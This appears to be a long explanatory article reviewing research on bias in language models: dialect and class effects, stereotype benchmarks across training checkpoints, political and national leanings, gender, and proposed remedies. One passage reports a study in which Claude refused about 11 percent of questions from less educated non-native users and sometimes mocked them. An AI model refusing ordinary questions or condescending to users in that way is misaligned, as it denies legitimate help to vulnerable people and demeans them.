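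Across 6,482 prompts, those from lower-class users averaged 27.0 words, compared with 22.3 for middle-class users and 18.4 for upper-class users. Lower-class users wrote "hello" and "thank you" more often and chose slightly more concrete words (2.66 against 2.57 on a five-point scale). They used chatbots less often, and less for work or study. The researchers suggest that richer people need fewer words because they have larger vocabularies, but their measures of vocabulary showed no significant difference.

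A simple program that guessed a writer's class from the words in a prompt scored 39 on a scale where 100 is perfect and always guessing the most common class scores 25. So the words in one prompt are only weak evidence of class, at least for a program that simple, but a chatbot that remembers months of conversations has far more text to draw on.

Another study led by Bassignana, *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that models don't imitate class differences very well. The team gave GPT-5, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-30B the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube captions to continue, then compared the continuations with the originals on 94 measures of style. The models adjusted some features, such as how often they used pronouns, but missed many others.

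When told the writer's class, the models often produced a caricature. All four exaggerated the real difference in word length, using shorter words for poorer writers and longer ones for richer writers. Mistral and Qwen also wrote longer posts for the upper class, although the real upper-class posts were shorter. When given longer openings, the models tended to match upper-class style better, as critics of web text would expect.

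There was little difference between the classes' writing to imitate, however. By one standard measure of readability, the lower-class Reddit posts scored at a school grade level of 7.04 and the upper-class posts at 7.18. The team had also identified class by topic, treating posts in forums about poverty and frugality as lower-class and posts in forums about hobbies such as golf and sailing as upper-class. A person asking how to pay the rent will write "I" more often than a person comparing sails, whatever their incomes, and some readers of a forum on frugality are well off.

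### Worse answers

The best-known test of how well language models serve less educated users is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). It put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, all long superseded, were less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described someone with little education. GPT-4's accuracy on the science questions did not drop significantly.

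Claude also refused to answer almost 11 percent of questions from less educated users who weren't native speakers, compared with 3.61 percent when it was given no user biography. In one refusal, it called a question's terminology "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent of the responses they examined from Claude to less educated users.

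Another language model wrote most of the biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge were caricatures. Few people tell a chatbot that they are uneducated and live in a village. *Who's Asking?*, a 2025 study of Claude Sonnet 3, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5, used reading levels instead of biographies and also found less accurate answers for users at a basic level. Sonnet 3.5 also gave these users simpler language and more examples, which is helpful as long as the answers are still correct.

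Dialect can lower a model's accuracy even when the prompt includes no biography of the user. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested models on problems in mathematics, logic, algorithms and planning, written in both Standard American and African-American English. Every model family tested, including Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the African-American English versions.

The gap in accuracy may come from the way models divide text into tokens. "Building" may be a single token, while "buildin'" becomes three. Yang made nine small models read the problems letter by letter, so that both versions were split the same way. The gap narrowed for four models and widened for five, so tokenization can't be the main explanation.

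Smaller differences in phrasing also affect what models write. *It's How You Ask* (Field, 2026) reports that four models wrote shorter, less formal and less sophisticated documents when a request contained hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?") and other features more common in women's writing. Signing the request with a woman's or a man's name made no consistent difference. Tests that only swap names, as many hiring studies do, would have missed the effect.

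The judgements models draw from how people write don't always favour the dominant group. According to *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), signs of identity in users' writing led models to recommend lower salaries for non-white applicants, but higher salaries for women than for men. The models also applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms.

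### Dialect, spelling and topic

Most of these experiments change several things at once. A typical pair of messages might be "He is usually late because the bus is slow" and "He be late cuz the bus slow". The second has two features of African-American grammar, the "be" that marks a habit and the missing "is", but it also has "cuz", a casual spelling that people of every race use. To separate the effect of grammar from that of spelling, a researcher would need four versions, one for each combination. In the invented example below, a model rates the writer's reliability from 1 to 5.

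| | Standard spelling | Casual spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard grammar | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Dialect grammar | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The gap between the first version and the last is 0.9. Spelling alone accounts for 0.3 of it and grammar alone for 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 appears only when they occur together. Comparing only the first and last versions would miss this breakdown and suggest a strong prejudice against the dialect.

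Translation can also change the meaning. Someone who didn't know the dialect might turn "He be late", which describes a habit, into "He is late", which is about today. Yang used a small model to score how similar texts were in meaning. Real tweets and their standard rewrites scored 0.92, slightly lower than tweets with a few letters swapped at random (0.956). Dialect versions that a program produced by applying grammar rules scored above 0.98. These versions preserve the meaning better, but real people may not write that way.

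Changing one grammar rule at a time avoids part of the problem. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues found that dialect reduced accuracy by up to 20 percent. Three features explained most of the drop in several dialects: "it" for "there" (as in "It's a bank on the corner"), a missing "is", and "y'all". The first two could make a question harder to follow, but "y'all" is unlikely to, and many white Southerners also say it, so neither misreading nor race explains the whole result.

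People who write in different dialects often write about different topics. Hofmann and colleagues therefore ran their test both on translated pairs, which isolate the dialect, and on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which are closer to the text a model receives in use.

How much this matters depends on what the model is deciding. An employer hiring a proofreader has a good reason to mark down "cuz" in a cover letter, but a landlord reading a letter from a prospective tenant doesn't. The habitual "be" isn't a mistake in either letter.

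## Whether the outlook comes from the corpus or from later training

Hofmann and colleagues found that post-training improved what models said about African Americans but not how they reacted to African American English. This suggests that the corpus and later training each account for part of a model's outlook, but two studies from 2026 disagree about which matters more. Yahia and colleagues concluded that developers must act during pretraining to remove stereotypes. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent concluded that models' preferences between countries originate in post-training.

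### Two tests for stereotypes

Yahia and colleagues relied mainly on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests from around 2020 that work even on a model too poorly trained to answer questions. Each item contains sentences that differ by only a few words. In CrowS-Pairs the difference is often the group, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". StereoSet mostly keeps the group and changes the description, as when girls are either more "soft" or more "determined" than boys. It also offers a word that makes no sense in the sentence, here "fish", to check that the model has learned some English.

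The model writes nothing. Researchers calculate the probability that it gives to each sentence, and count it as preferring the stereotype if

log P(stereotype) / length > log P(alternative) / length

where length is measured in bytes, roughly the number of letters. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotype wins, and 50 is supposed to be neutral.

Both tests have known faults, and neither covers caste. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which introduced the first, reports that 80 percent of its items held up when crowd workers checked a sample, compared with 62 percent of StereoSet's. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) reports considerable noise in both. Yahia and colleagues used a later version of CrowS-Pairs with some items corrected.

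How biased a model appears can also depend on the test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five reward models, programs that score a model's answers during post-training. One, ArmoRM-8B, showed almost no gender bias on WinoGender, a test about occupations, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference of the five for stereotyped sentences about gender.

It's also doubtful that 50 is neutral. Yahia and colleagues scored OLMo 2 1B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, before it was trained. Its overall CrowS-Pairs score was 46.1, but it scored only 20.7 on religion and 26.9 on sexual orientation. Its weights were still random, so these scores can't reflect views about any group. The likely reason for the low scores is that an untrained model assigns all tokens about the same probability, so dividing by length favours whichever sentence has longer words, and "Christian"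 is longer than "Muslim" or "Jewish".

After 20,000 steps of training, the religion score had doubled to 41.4. That score is usually read as bias against the stereotypes, even though the model had moved a long way towards them. Changes in a score during training are therefore more informative than the score itself.

### 780 checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, including some from three sizes of OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters) and from the older Pythia models. In OLMo 2 1B, the bias scores rose most steeply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82 percent of pretraining. They levelled off at about the same time as the model's general language skills and changed little afterwards.

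To find out whether the stereotypes came from the corpus, the researchers counted words in samples of the models' training text. For the sentence "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "Italy" and "lazy", treating the words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. They then subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent", the word in the alternative sentence. A positive result means "Italy" is more strongly associated with the stereotype than with the alternative in the corpus.

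At the start of training, these results were unrelated to the model's preferences. From step 2,000, the model tended to prefer the stereotype in the same pairs where the corpus favoured it, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. The relationship lasted through post-training. This is good evidence that the model learned the stereotypes from how its training text depicts groups, though it does not show who wrote that text.

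The researchers also examined the internals of three small models (OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B) before and after post-training. They weakened the preference for "lazy" by adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy", then restored the original numbers at one point in the network at a time to see where the preference came back. Numbers from the base model restored it in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own numbers did, and the reverse was also true, so post-training had apparently left the stereotype in the same part of the network.

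The strength of the preference changed modestly and in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, it grew by 14.1 percent in OLMo 2 and 9.7 percent in Qwen, but shrank by 8.9 percent in Llama. For stereotypes about race, it shrank slightly in all three models.

These results are easy to overread because the main tests measure only the probability that a finished chatbot assigns to sentences. A chatbot trained to object whenever someone called Italians lazy could still assign that sentence the same probability as before. Yahia and colleagues also used BBQ, which tests how models answer questions, but the two smaller OLMo 2 models kept choosing the same answer letters whatever the question, which can push the bias score towards zero. The results therefore show that the association barely changed after early pretraining, but the answers users see may not reflect this.

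### Data recipes and random seeds

If stereotypes come from the corpus, models trained on different corpora should differ in their stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models with the same design but different mixtures of training text. The models had broadly similar stereotypes, and the differences followed no simple pattern. For example, leaving out Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50 on both tests but moved the race score up on one test and down on the other.

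The effect of mixing corpora was just as unpredictable. A model trained only on the Dolma 1.7 corpus scored 60.97 on StereoSet, and one trained only on DCLM-Baseline scored 61.92. A model trained on a mixture with 75 percent DCLM-Baseline scored 63.49, higher than either.

One quality filter, which kept the 10 percent of documents that a classifier rated highest, seemed to have opposite effects on the CrowS-Pairs score for two corpora. It raised the score by 3.70 points on a corpus of filtered Common Crawl pages but lowered it by 1.85 points on DCLM-Baseline. The StereoSet score rose on both, by 2.00 and 1.00 points respectively.

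Some of these differences may be due to chance. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and the researchers also compared ten copies of Pythia 410M that differed only in their seeds. The copies' overall CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, so two copies would typically differ by about √2 × 1.21 = 1.7 points by chance. The filter's 1.85-point reduction is hardly larger than that. The 3.70-point increase is more convincing, but each recipe had only one run, and nobody knows whether chance matters equally in the larger models.

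Chance affects scores even more in small categories. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44 points across the ten seeds, but the category has only 72 pairs, so that range is a difference of just 14 pairs. If a developer reported that a new filter had halved bias about appearance, the drop might be due to the choice of seed rather than the filter.

### Verdicts on disputes between countries

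Bladon and Bent tested models' opinions instead of their associations. They used seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each released in both base and post-trained versions. Three came from Western companies (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 4 8B) and four from Chinese companies.

Each model read about an invented incident between two countries and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. One side claims a navigation error and the other says the incursion was deliberate. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and also asked which country had acted less justifiably. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually switched their answer when the question was reversed.

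They measured the preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model chooses a given country. A score of 0 means even odds. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the score for China went from −0.15 in the base model to +2.91 after post-training:

- before: e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86, so the odds were about 0.86 to 1
- after: e^(2.91) ≈ 18, so the odds were about 18 to 1

The probability of choosing China rose from 46 to 95 percent. (The paper calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is where Qwen finished. The odds grew about 21-fold.)

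None of the other Chinese models ended up clearly favouring China:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Final odds of choosing China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.5 to 1 |

The three Western models all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of the seven models as moving in their maker's direction, with Yi as the exception. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. A second test, which takes the size of the shifts into account, gives about one in thirty, but seven models are too few to settle the matter.

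GLM weakens the count further. Its base model was strongly against China and had large preferences among other countries too, unlike the other six. Bladon and Bent suspect that it had already been trained on example instructions, so they leave it out when they say that base models are near neutral, but they include it among the six models that moved in their maker's direction. Without it, the count is five out of six.

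"Near neutral" also slightly overstates how balanced the six remaining base models were. All of them leaned slightly against China, with scores between −0.73 and −0.15, and the lowest-scoring model had odds of about 0.5 to 1.

Qwen's preference persisted in some checks. The score remained at +1.37 when the researchers told the model to be as neutral as possible. The preference also extended to invented countries, where Qwen favored "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least. But when Qwen had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before its answer, the score fell to +0.84, and it chose China in only about half of 60 answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a border dispute will nearly always get reasoning, so the 18-to-1 odds are probably higher than what users see.

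The cause of a model's shift toward its maker's outlook is also uncertain. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. According to *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a company's region also affects its choice of training data and the languages its model supports, and these influences are hard to separate. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether any company intended the shift, which might be a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness.

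### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies measured different things, so they could both be right. To predict web text well, a model has to learn which words tend to appear with "Italy" or "nurse". Judging who was to blame for an invented incident helps prediction much less, because the web contains many sides of most disputes. A post-trained assistant needs a default judgment because it has to answer from one consistent point of view.

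Each study's test also suits the training stage to which the study attributes the outlook. Yahia and colleagues' sentence probabilities bypass much of what post-training changes. Bladon and Bent's multiple-choice questions suit models that have learned to answer questions. A base model may treat the question as part of an exam and give both letters even odds because it can't predict which is correct. Mistral's base model hardly ever chose either letter. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences their questions don't bring out. A better test would have base models continue news reports about the same incidents and count how often the continuations blame each country.

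Their data contain weak evidence of such a preference. When they used a language model to translate the scenarios into Chinese, all seven base models became more favourable to China, by 0.06 to 0.81. Most of the shifts are small, and the machine translation may have affected the results. But post-training can't have caused the shifts, except perhaps in GLM, and one would expect them if Chinese web text is more favourable to China than English text is.

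### State media in the corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) showed more directly that pretraining text can change a model's verdicts. The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus drawn partly from Common Crawl, for long passages that matched Chinese state media. For state media, they used newspaper articles that followed government scripts and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought.

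Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus. That is about 41 times as many documents as Chinese Wikipedia supplied. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

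Next, they took Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model trained on little Chinese text, and pretrained it further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or random pages from CulturaX. They then gave each version the same kind of post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but by less.

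One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on random pages both answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

This experiment changed the text and kept the later training the same, so it shows that a verdict can come from the corpus and survive post-training. It doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models. The scripted articles were among the last texts Llama was trained on before post-training, while in a commercial model's training data they are scattered among trillions of words, often with far more Chinese text.

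Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each prompt was in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the researchers report that the language difference also appears in models from 2026.

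The pattern extends beyond China. In 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the local language than in English if the country had little press freedom. This is only a correlation, and countries with and without a free press differ in many other ways. Still, the result fits Gramsci's account of how newspapers spread a ruling group's outlook.

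### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

The political balance of training text matters if the corpus can shape a model's verdicts. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to label samples of the data behind Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

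| Training data | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

On news articles that people had already labelled, the models correctly identified 59 percent of the left-leaning ones and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. The count and the survey of Reddit's users both fit Zuckerman's description of a web written mostly by liberals.

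Both sides of the argument about post-training can cite Olmo 3's training data. Political text is less common in the post-training data than in the pretraining data, but it is much more one-sided. This imbalance is consistent with the Trump administration's view that developers' choices make models liberal, although nobody has shown that Olmo 3's developers intended it.

On the other hand, Olmo 3's base model already had the lean. Ceron and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 239 policy statements, such as one in favour of free childcare, and sorted the answers into eight issues. To reduce the influence of wording, they phrased each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each wording. The base model leaned in the same direction as the finished model on all eight issues, though often more weakly. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that associations come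 from the corpus and opinions from post-training.

Models also tended to favour the policies that their training data favoured, with an average correlation of 0.88. But the four pretraining datasets also agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon 2's opinions would match Olmo 3's corpus nearly as well as its own. With only eight issues and datasets this similar, the 0.88 correlation can't show which text a model learned its opinions from.

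### Harsher judgements of men

Gender is the clearest example of how both the corpus and later training can affect the same model. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now obsolete. They wrote sentences in the style of schoolchildren and asked the models to imagine who had written each one. The models nearly always attributed stereotypically feminine sentences to girls, but they often attributed stereotypically masculine ones to girls too. For example, GPT-3.5 attributed a misspelled sentence about playing football with a cousin called Michael to a girl all ten times.

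The researchers measured how often the answers departed from the stereotype, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). For GPT-3.5, the average was 0.05 for feminine sentences and 0.54 for masculine ones. GPT-4o showed a smaller gap, with averages of 0.03 and 0.25.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 moral dilemmas. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), it rated its agreement with harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse at 1, harassing a man at 3.34 and sacrificing a person's life at 3.61. In another dilemma, a bomb disposal expert could disarm a nuclear bomb only by violently attacking an innocent bystander. GPT-4 rated the attack at 6.40 if a woman attacked a man and 1.75 if a man attacked a woman. But when the researchers asked it to rank such acts by how wrong they were, the victim's sex made no difference.

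Fulgu and Capraro attribute these results to post-training. They argue mainly that people don't judge this way, so the models are unlikely to have learned it from people's writing. In a survey they cite, only 13 percent of respondents considered rape worse than homicide. They also note that GPT-3.5 sometimes gave "diversity" as its reason for choosing a girl, but a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of the cause. They tested no base model, so they couldn't check whether the asymmetry was there before post-training.

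*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with versions from three successive stages of later training. Each version wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify gender. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 3.14 times after training on problems with checkable solutions.

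The order of the occupations stayed much the same. Suppose women were 20 percent of the people the base model generated in one job and 60 percent in another. Multiplying the odds of a woman by 3.14 raises these shares to 44 and 82 percent, but the second job still has the higher share. Post-training can therefore change a model's default while leaving the stereotype in place, as one would expect if Yahia and colleagues are right about associations and Fulgu and Capraro are right about the push towards women.

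Part of the first increase may come from a change in the prompt. The base model continued the opening of a story, while the later versions received an instruction to write one. This change can't explain the later increases, because those versions all received the same instruction.

The training examples don't explain the change either. They contain only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appear in them mainly with men. Perhaps a small number of stories with heroines caused the change, and a count over 2.1 million examples on every subject would hide them. Reward models don't offer a simple explanation, since the five in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* were not all gender-biased in the same direction.

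Newer models still judge men more harshly. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 confessions of bad behaviour and gave ten models a man's and a woman's version of each. In one, a beekeeper spends money meant for the bees' winter sugar without asking the partner who helps run the hives. In conflicts between couples, GPT-5.4 put the whole blame on the narrator in about 90 percent of cases with male narrators and 68 percent with female narrators. The average gap across the ten models was 23 percentage points.

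In these stories, changing the narrator's sex also changed the partner's, so the models may have been reacting to the victim being female rather than the wrongdoer being male. The average gap was only about 6 points in stories about conflicts at work or in public, which never stated the other person's sex.

This double standard may come from post-training too, but it could also be a stereotype learned from web text. Web text about controlling or violent partners is probably mostly about men, and a model that learned this association might treat a man's confession as more threatening than a woman's. Researchers could use Olmo 3's published checkpoints to find out at which stage of training the difference appears.

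## Whether a different corpus would help

The critics and their opponents propose different remedies because they blame different causes. Bender and colleagues want developers to document their text and collect no more than they can describe. Critics who see the problem as colonial want different people in charge. Khanna and Li think "adding more data" is not enough, and want speakers to govern the datasets in their own languages and share in the revenue from models trained on them. Bryson would leave the text as it is and add explicit rules on top. People who blame post-training would change the raters and the example answers. Those who stress a model's many perspectives would let users ask for the one they want.

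### Describing the text

Two of the critics had designed forms for documenting datasets before they wrote about stochastic parrots. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in 2018. It answers a fixed list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, recommended uses and maintenance. One question is whether the data identifies groups, for instance by age or gender, and how large each group is. The OSAI Index, which compares the openness of AI models, includes a datasheet among its criteria.

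Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement in the same year, for language data. It records which variety of a language the text is in, such as Nigerian English, and the situation in which people were speaking or writing. It also records the age, gender, ethnicity, first language and class of the people who produced the text, and the same kind of information about the annotators.

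Researchers who record interviews can fill in a data statement by asking the speakers, but they can't ask the writers of three billion crawled pages. Even *AboutMe* declined to guess the race or gender of the web writers it studied. Most of a data statement for a web corpus would therefore be blank, although the blanks would at least show users that the information is unknown.

The European Union has made a weaker kind of documentation compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies the contents. Developers must name the large public datasets they used, describe the languages, and state which of three very broad ranges the amount of text falls into. They don't have to disclose the exact mixture. The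 duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's template has a box for "national/regional or demographic specificities", but developers need to fill it in only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. A company that never looked into who wrote its text can honestly leave it empty. Open Future's *AIA transparency template blueprint v.2.0* (2024), proposed before the Commission settled on its template, would have gone further by having developers estimate, where feasible, what share of each dataset came from different languages, regions and other relevant categories.

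The template's most useful requirement for learning about authors is a list of the websites that supplied the most crawled text. Large developers must list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken. A reader could look up those sites to get some idea of who writes for them. But a few days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawls.

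OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which followed in September, doesn't name them either. It gives categories such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It describes the languages as "multilingual, with strong English coverage", and the only public dataset it names is Common Crawl. It contains no information about who wrote the content. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic under a similar Californian law were just as general.

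The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the European summaries. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 summaries by early December 2026. Another 46 models seemed to need a summary but had none. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's models got a C and a D+. Small open projects got the best grades.

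A developer can earn a good grade by filling in the form well without revealing whose writing is in the corpus. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gave the image company Bria a B+ and an A for a model trained only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, got a C+ for usefulness, even though its makers volunteered more about regions and languages than they had to. They mentioned, for example, that the data included the Wikipedias in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages of Poland.

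### Collecting more widely

Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, is one of the most ambitious attempts to train on a broader corpus. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. Post-training covered 149 languages. The team published the data recipes and intermediate checkpoints along with the models.

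About 40 percent of Apertus's pretraining text isn't English, a much larger share than in most open models. In Common Crawl, 60 percent of documents are in other languages, but the Apertus figure counts tokens rather than documents, and Apertus also trained on code and mathematics. The team also didn't try to correct the balance among the other languages. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5, the amount of text in each language follows its "natural frequency" on the web. That rule gets many small languages into a model for the first time, but it also preserves the kind of mismatch Khanna and Li found between Javanese and Icelandic.

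The evidence for Apertus is mostly about skill. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports that the smaller of the new models leads fully open models of its size on cultural benchmarks. A model can do well on questions about a country's food, festivals and history and still have an outsider's opinions, so a high score doesn't establish a different outlook. The developers also train Apertus towards a published charter of values written in Switzerland, and any unusual opinions in the finished model might come from that charter rather than the 1,811 languages. Because the base models are public, anyone could test this by putting the same survey questions to the base and finished versions.

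India is building national models, and one aim of the government's IndiaAI Mission is to reduce bias by training mainly on data about Indians. *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (Madgula, 2026) describes the launches that accompanied a summit in New Delhi in February. They included two language models, with 30 and 105 billion parameters, that the company Sarvam trained from scratch in India. At the launch, though, Sarvam's claims were about capability, such as beating Google's Gemini Flash and DeepSeek R1 on several tests. Those claims don't establish whether its models would write about fewer Brahmins and more Dalits than GPT-4 Turbo did.

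There is reason to doubt that a corpus in Indian languages would help, partly because much of the available text was translated from English. Translation can also add bias, as an example from Madva and colleagues shows. "I went to a movie yesterday with my friend" doesn't reveal the speaker's sex, but the Hindi verb must be masculine or feminine, so a translator has to choose. A program that usually chose the masculine, as older models did in other languages, would add many men to a Hindi corpus whom no Hindi speaker had written about.

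Text written by a model has the same problem. OpenAI writes in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that it generates training data for languages where specialised data is scarce. This may well improve the model's grammar in those languages, but the generated sentences come from a model trained on little text by people who speak them.

The other reason is that a national corpus reflects national hierarchies. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of bias about communities in the Indian state of Goa, found above-chance caste bias in English in all five of the small, older models it covered (53.5 to 67.3 percent, where 50 is neutral), although only three of the results were statistically significant. MuRIL and IndicBERT-v2, which were built for Indian languages, were 16.1 and 20.1 points more biased about groups known all over India than about local Goan ones. One would expect this gap if they had learned national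 stereotypes from Indian text. *AmchiBias* attributes the caste bias to caste hierarchy in Indian-language web text, but general multilingual models showed caste bias too, so the result doesn't show that Indian corpora in particular are the cause.

*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested five families of open models in English and seven Indian languages and found more bias in the Indian languages. The models included earlier ones from Sarvam, which scored in the middle of the range on one measure of caste bias. The difference between languages isn't clear evidence about the training text, because models may understand Assamese or Odia less well and guess. But the results don't support the hope that more Indian text would by itself make a model fairer to Dalits.

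### Letting speakers decide

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put community control into practice. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language. In ten days it collected about 310 hours of labelled speech, enough to build a speech recogniser.

Te Hiku looks after the recordings without claiming to own them, under a licence named for *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Users must ask permission, respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to, and pass the benefits back to Māori. An ordinary open licence would have let any company download the recordings and sell products built from them back to the people who made the recordings, which is the extraction that critics of colonialism object to.

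The project shows that a small community can collect good data on its own terms, but it isn't evidence that a model trained on such data has a different outlook, because a speech recogniser only transcribes what people say. The licence also covers only what Te Hiku holds, and OpenAI trained its speech model, Whisper, on more than a thousand hours of web audio labelled as Māori.

Some groups may not want anyone to collect their writing. A corpus labelled by caste could help a developer check whether it lacks writing by Dalits, but it could also help someone build a program that identifies Dalits from their prose. People who write candidly on a forum for transgender teenagers may prefer a model that knows less about them. Critics who call every gap in a corpus an exclusion overlook the possibility that some people prefer to be left out, as do developers who fill a gap without asking the people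 concerned.

Website owners can already refuse to some extent. The Apertus team removed pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling, including copies from earlier crawls. According to slides by Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, this took out 8 percent of the English data and 4 percent of the rest. A corpus that was half English would still be about 49 percent English afterward, so honoring opt-outs hardly changes the balance of languages. Only a site's owner can opt out, though, so members of a forum can't do so on their own.

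### Rewriting and adding text

Developers can also alter the text they already have. In 2022 Rebecca Qian and colleagues at Meta trained a program on about 98,000 human-written rewrites that each changed the gender, race or age of someone in a passage. They used the program to alter a pretraining corpus, then trained a new version of RoBERTa on the result. The new version was less biased than the ordinary one on most of their tests and did about as well on standard language tasks.

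Swapping changes who a text depicts but not who wrote it. It may turn a page about a surgeon and his wife into one about a surgeon and her husband, but the same person still chose what to write about. It also can't add people the text leaves out, such as night cleaners missing from a plan for an office move. Swapping can also make true sentences false, as it would on a page about Henry VIII and his six wives, so a developer has to decide which facts to protect.

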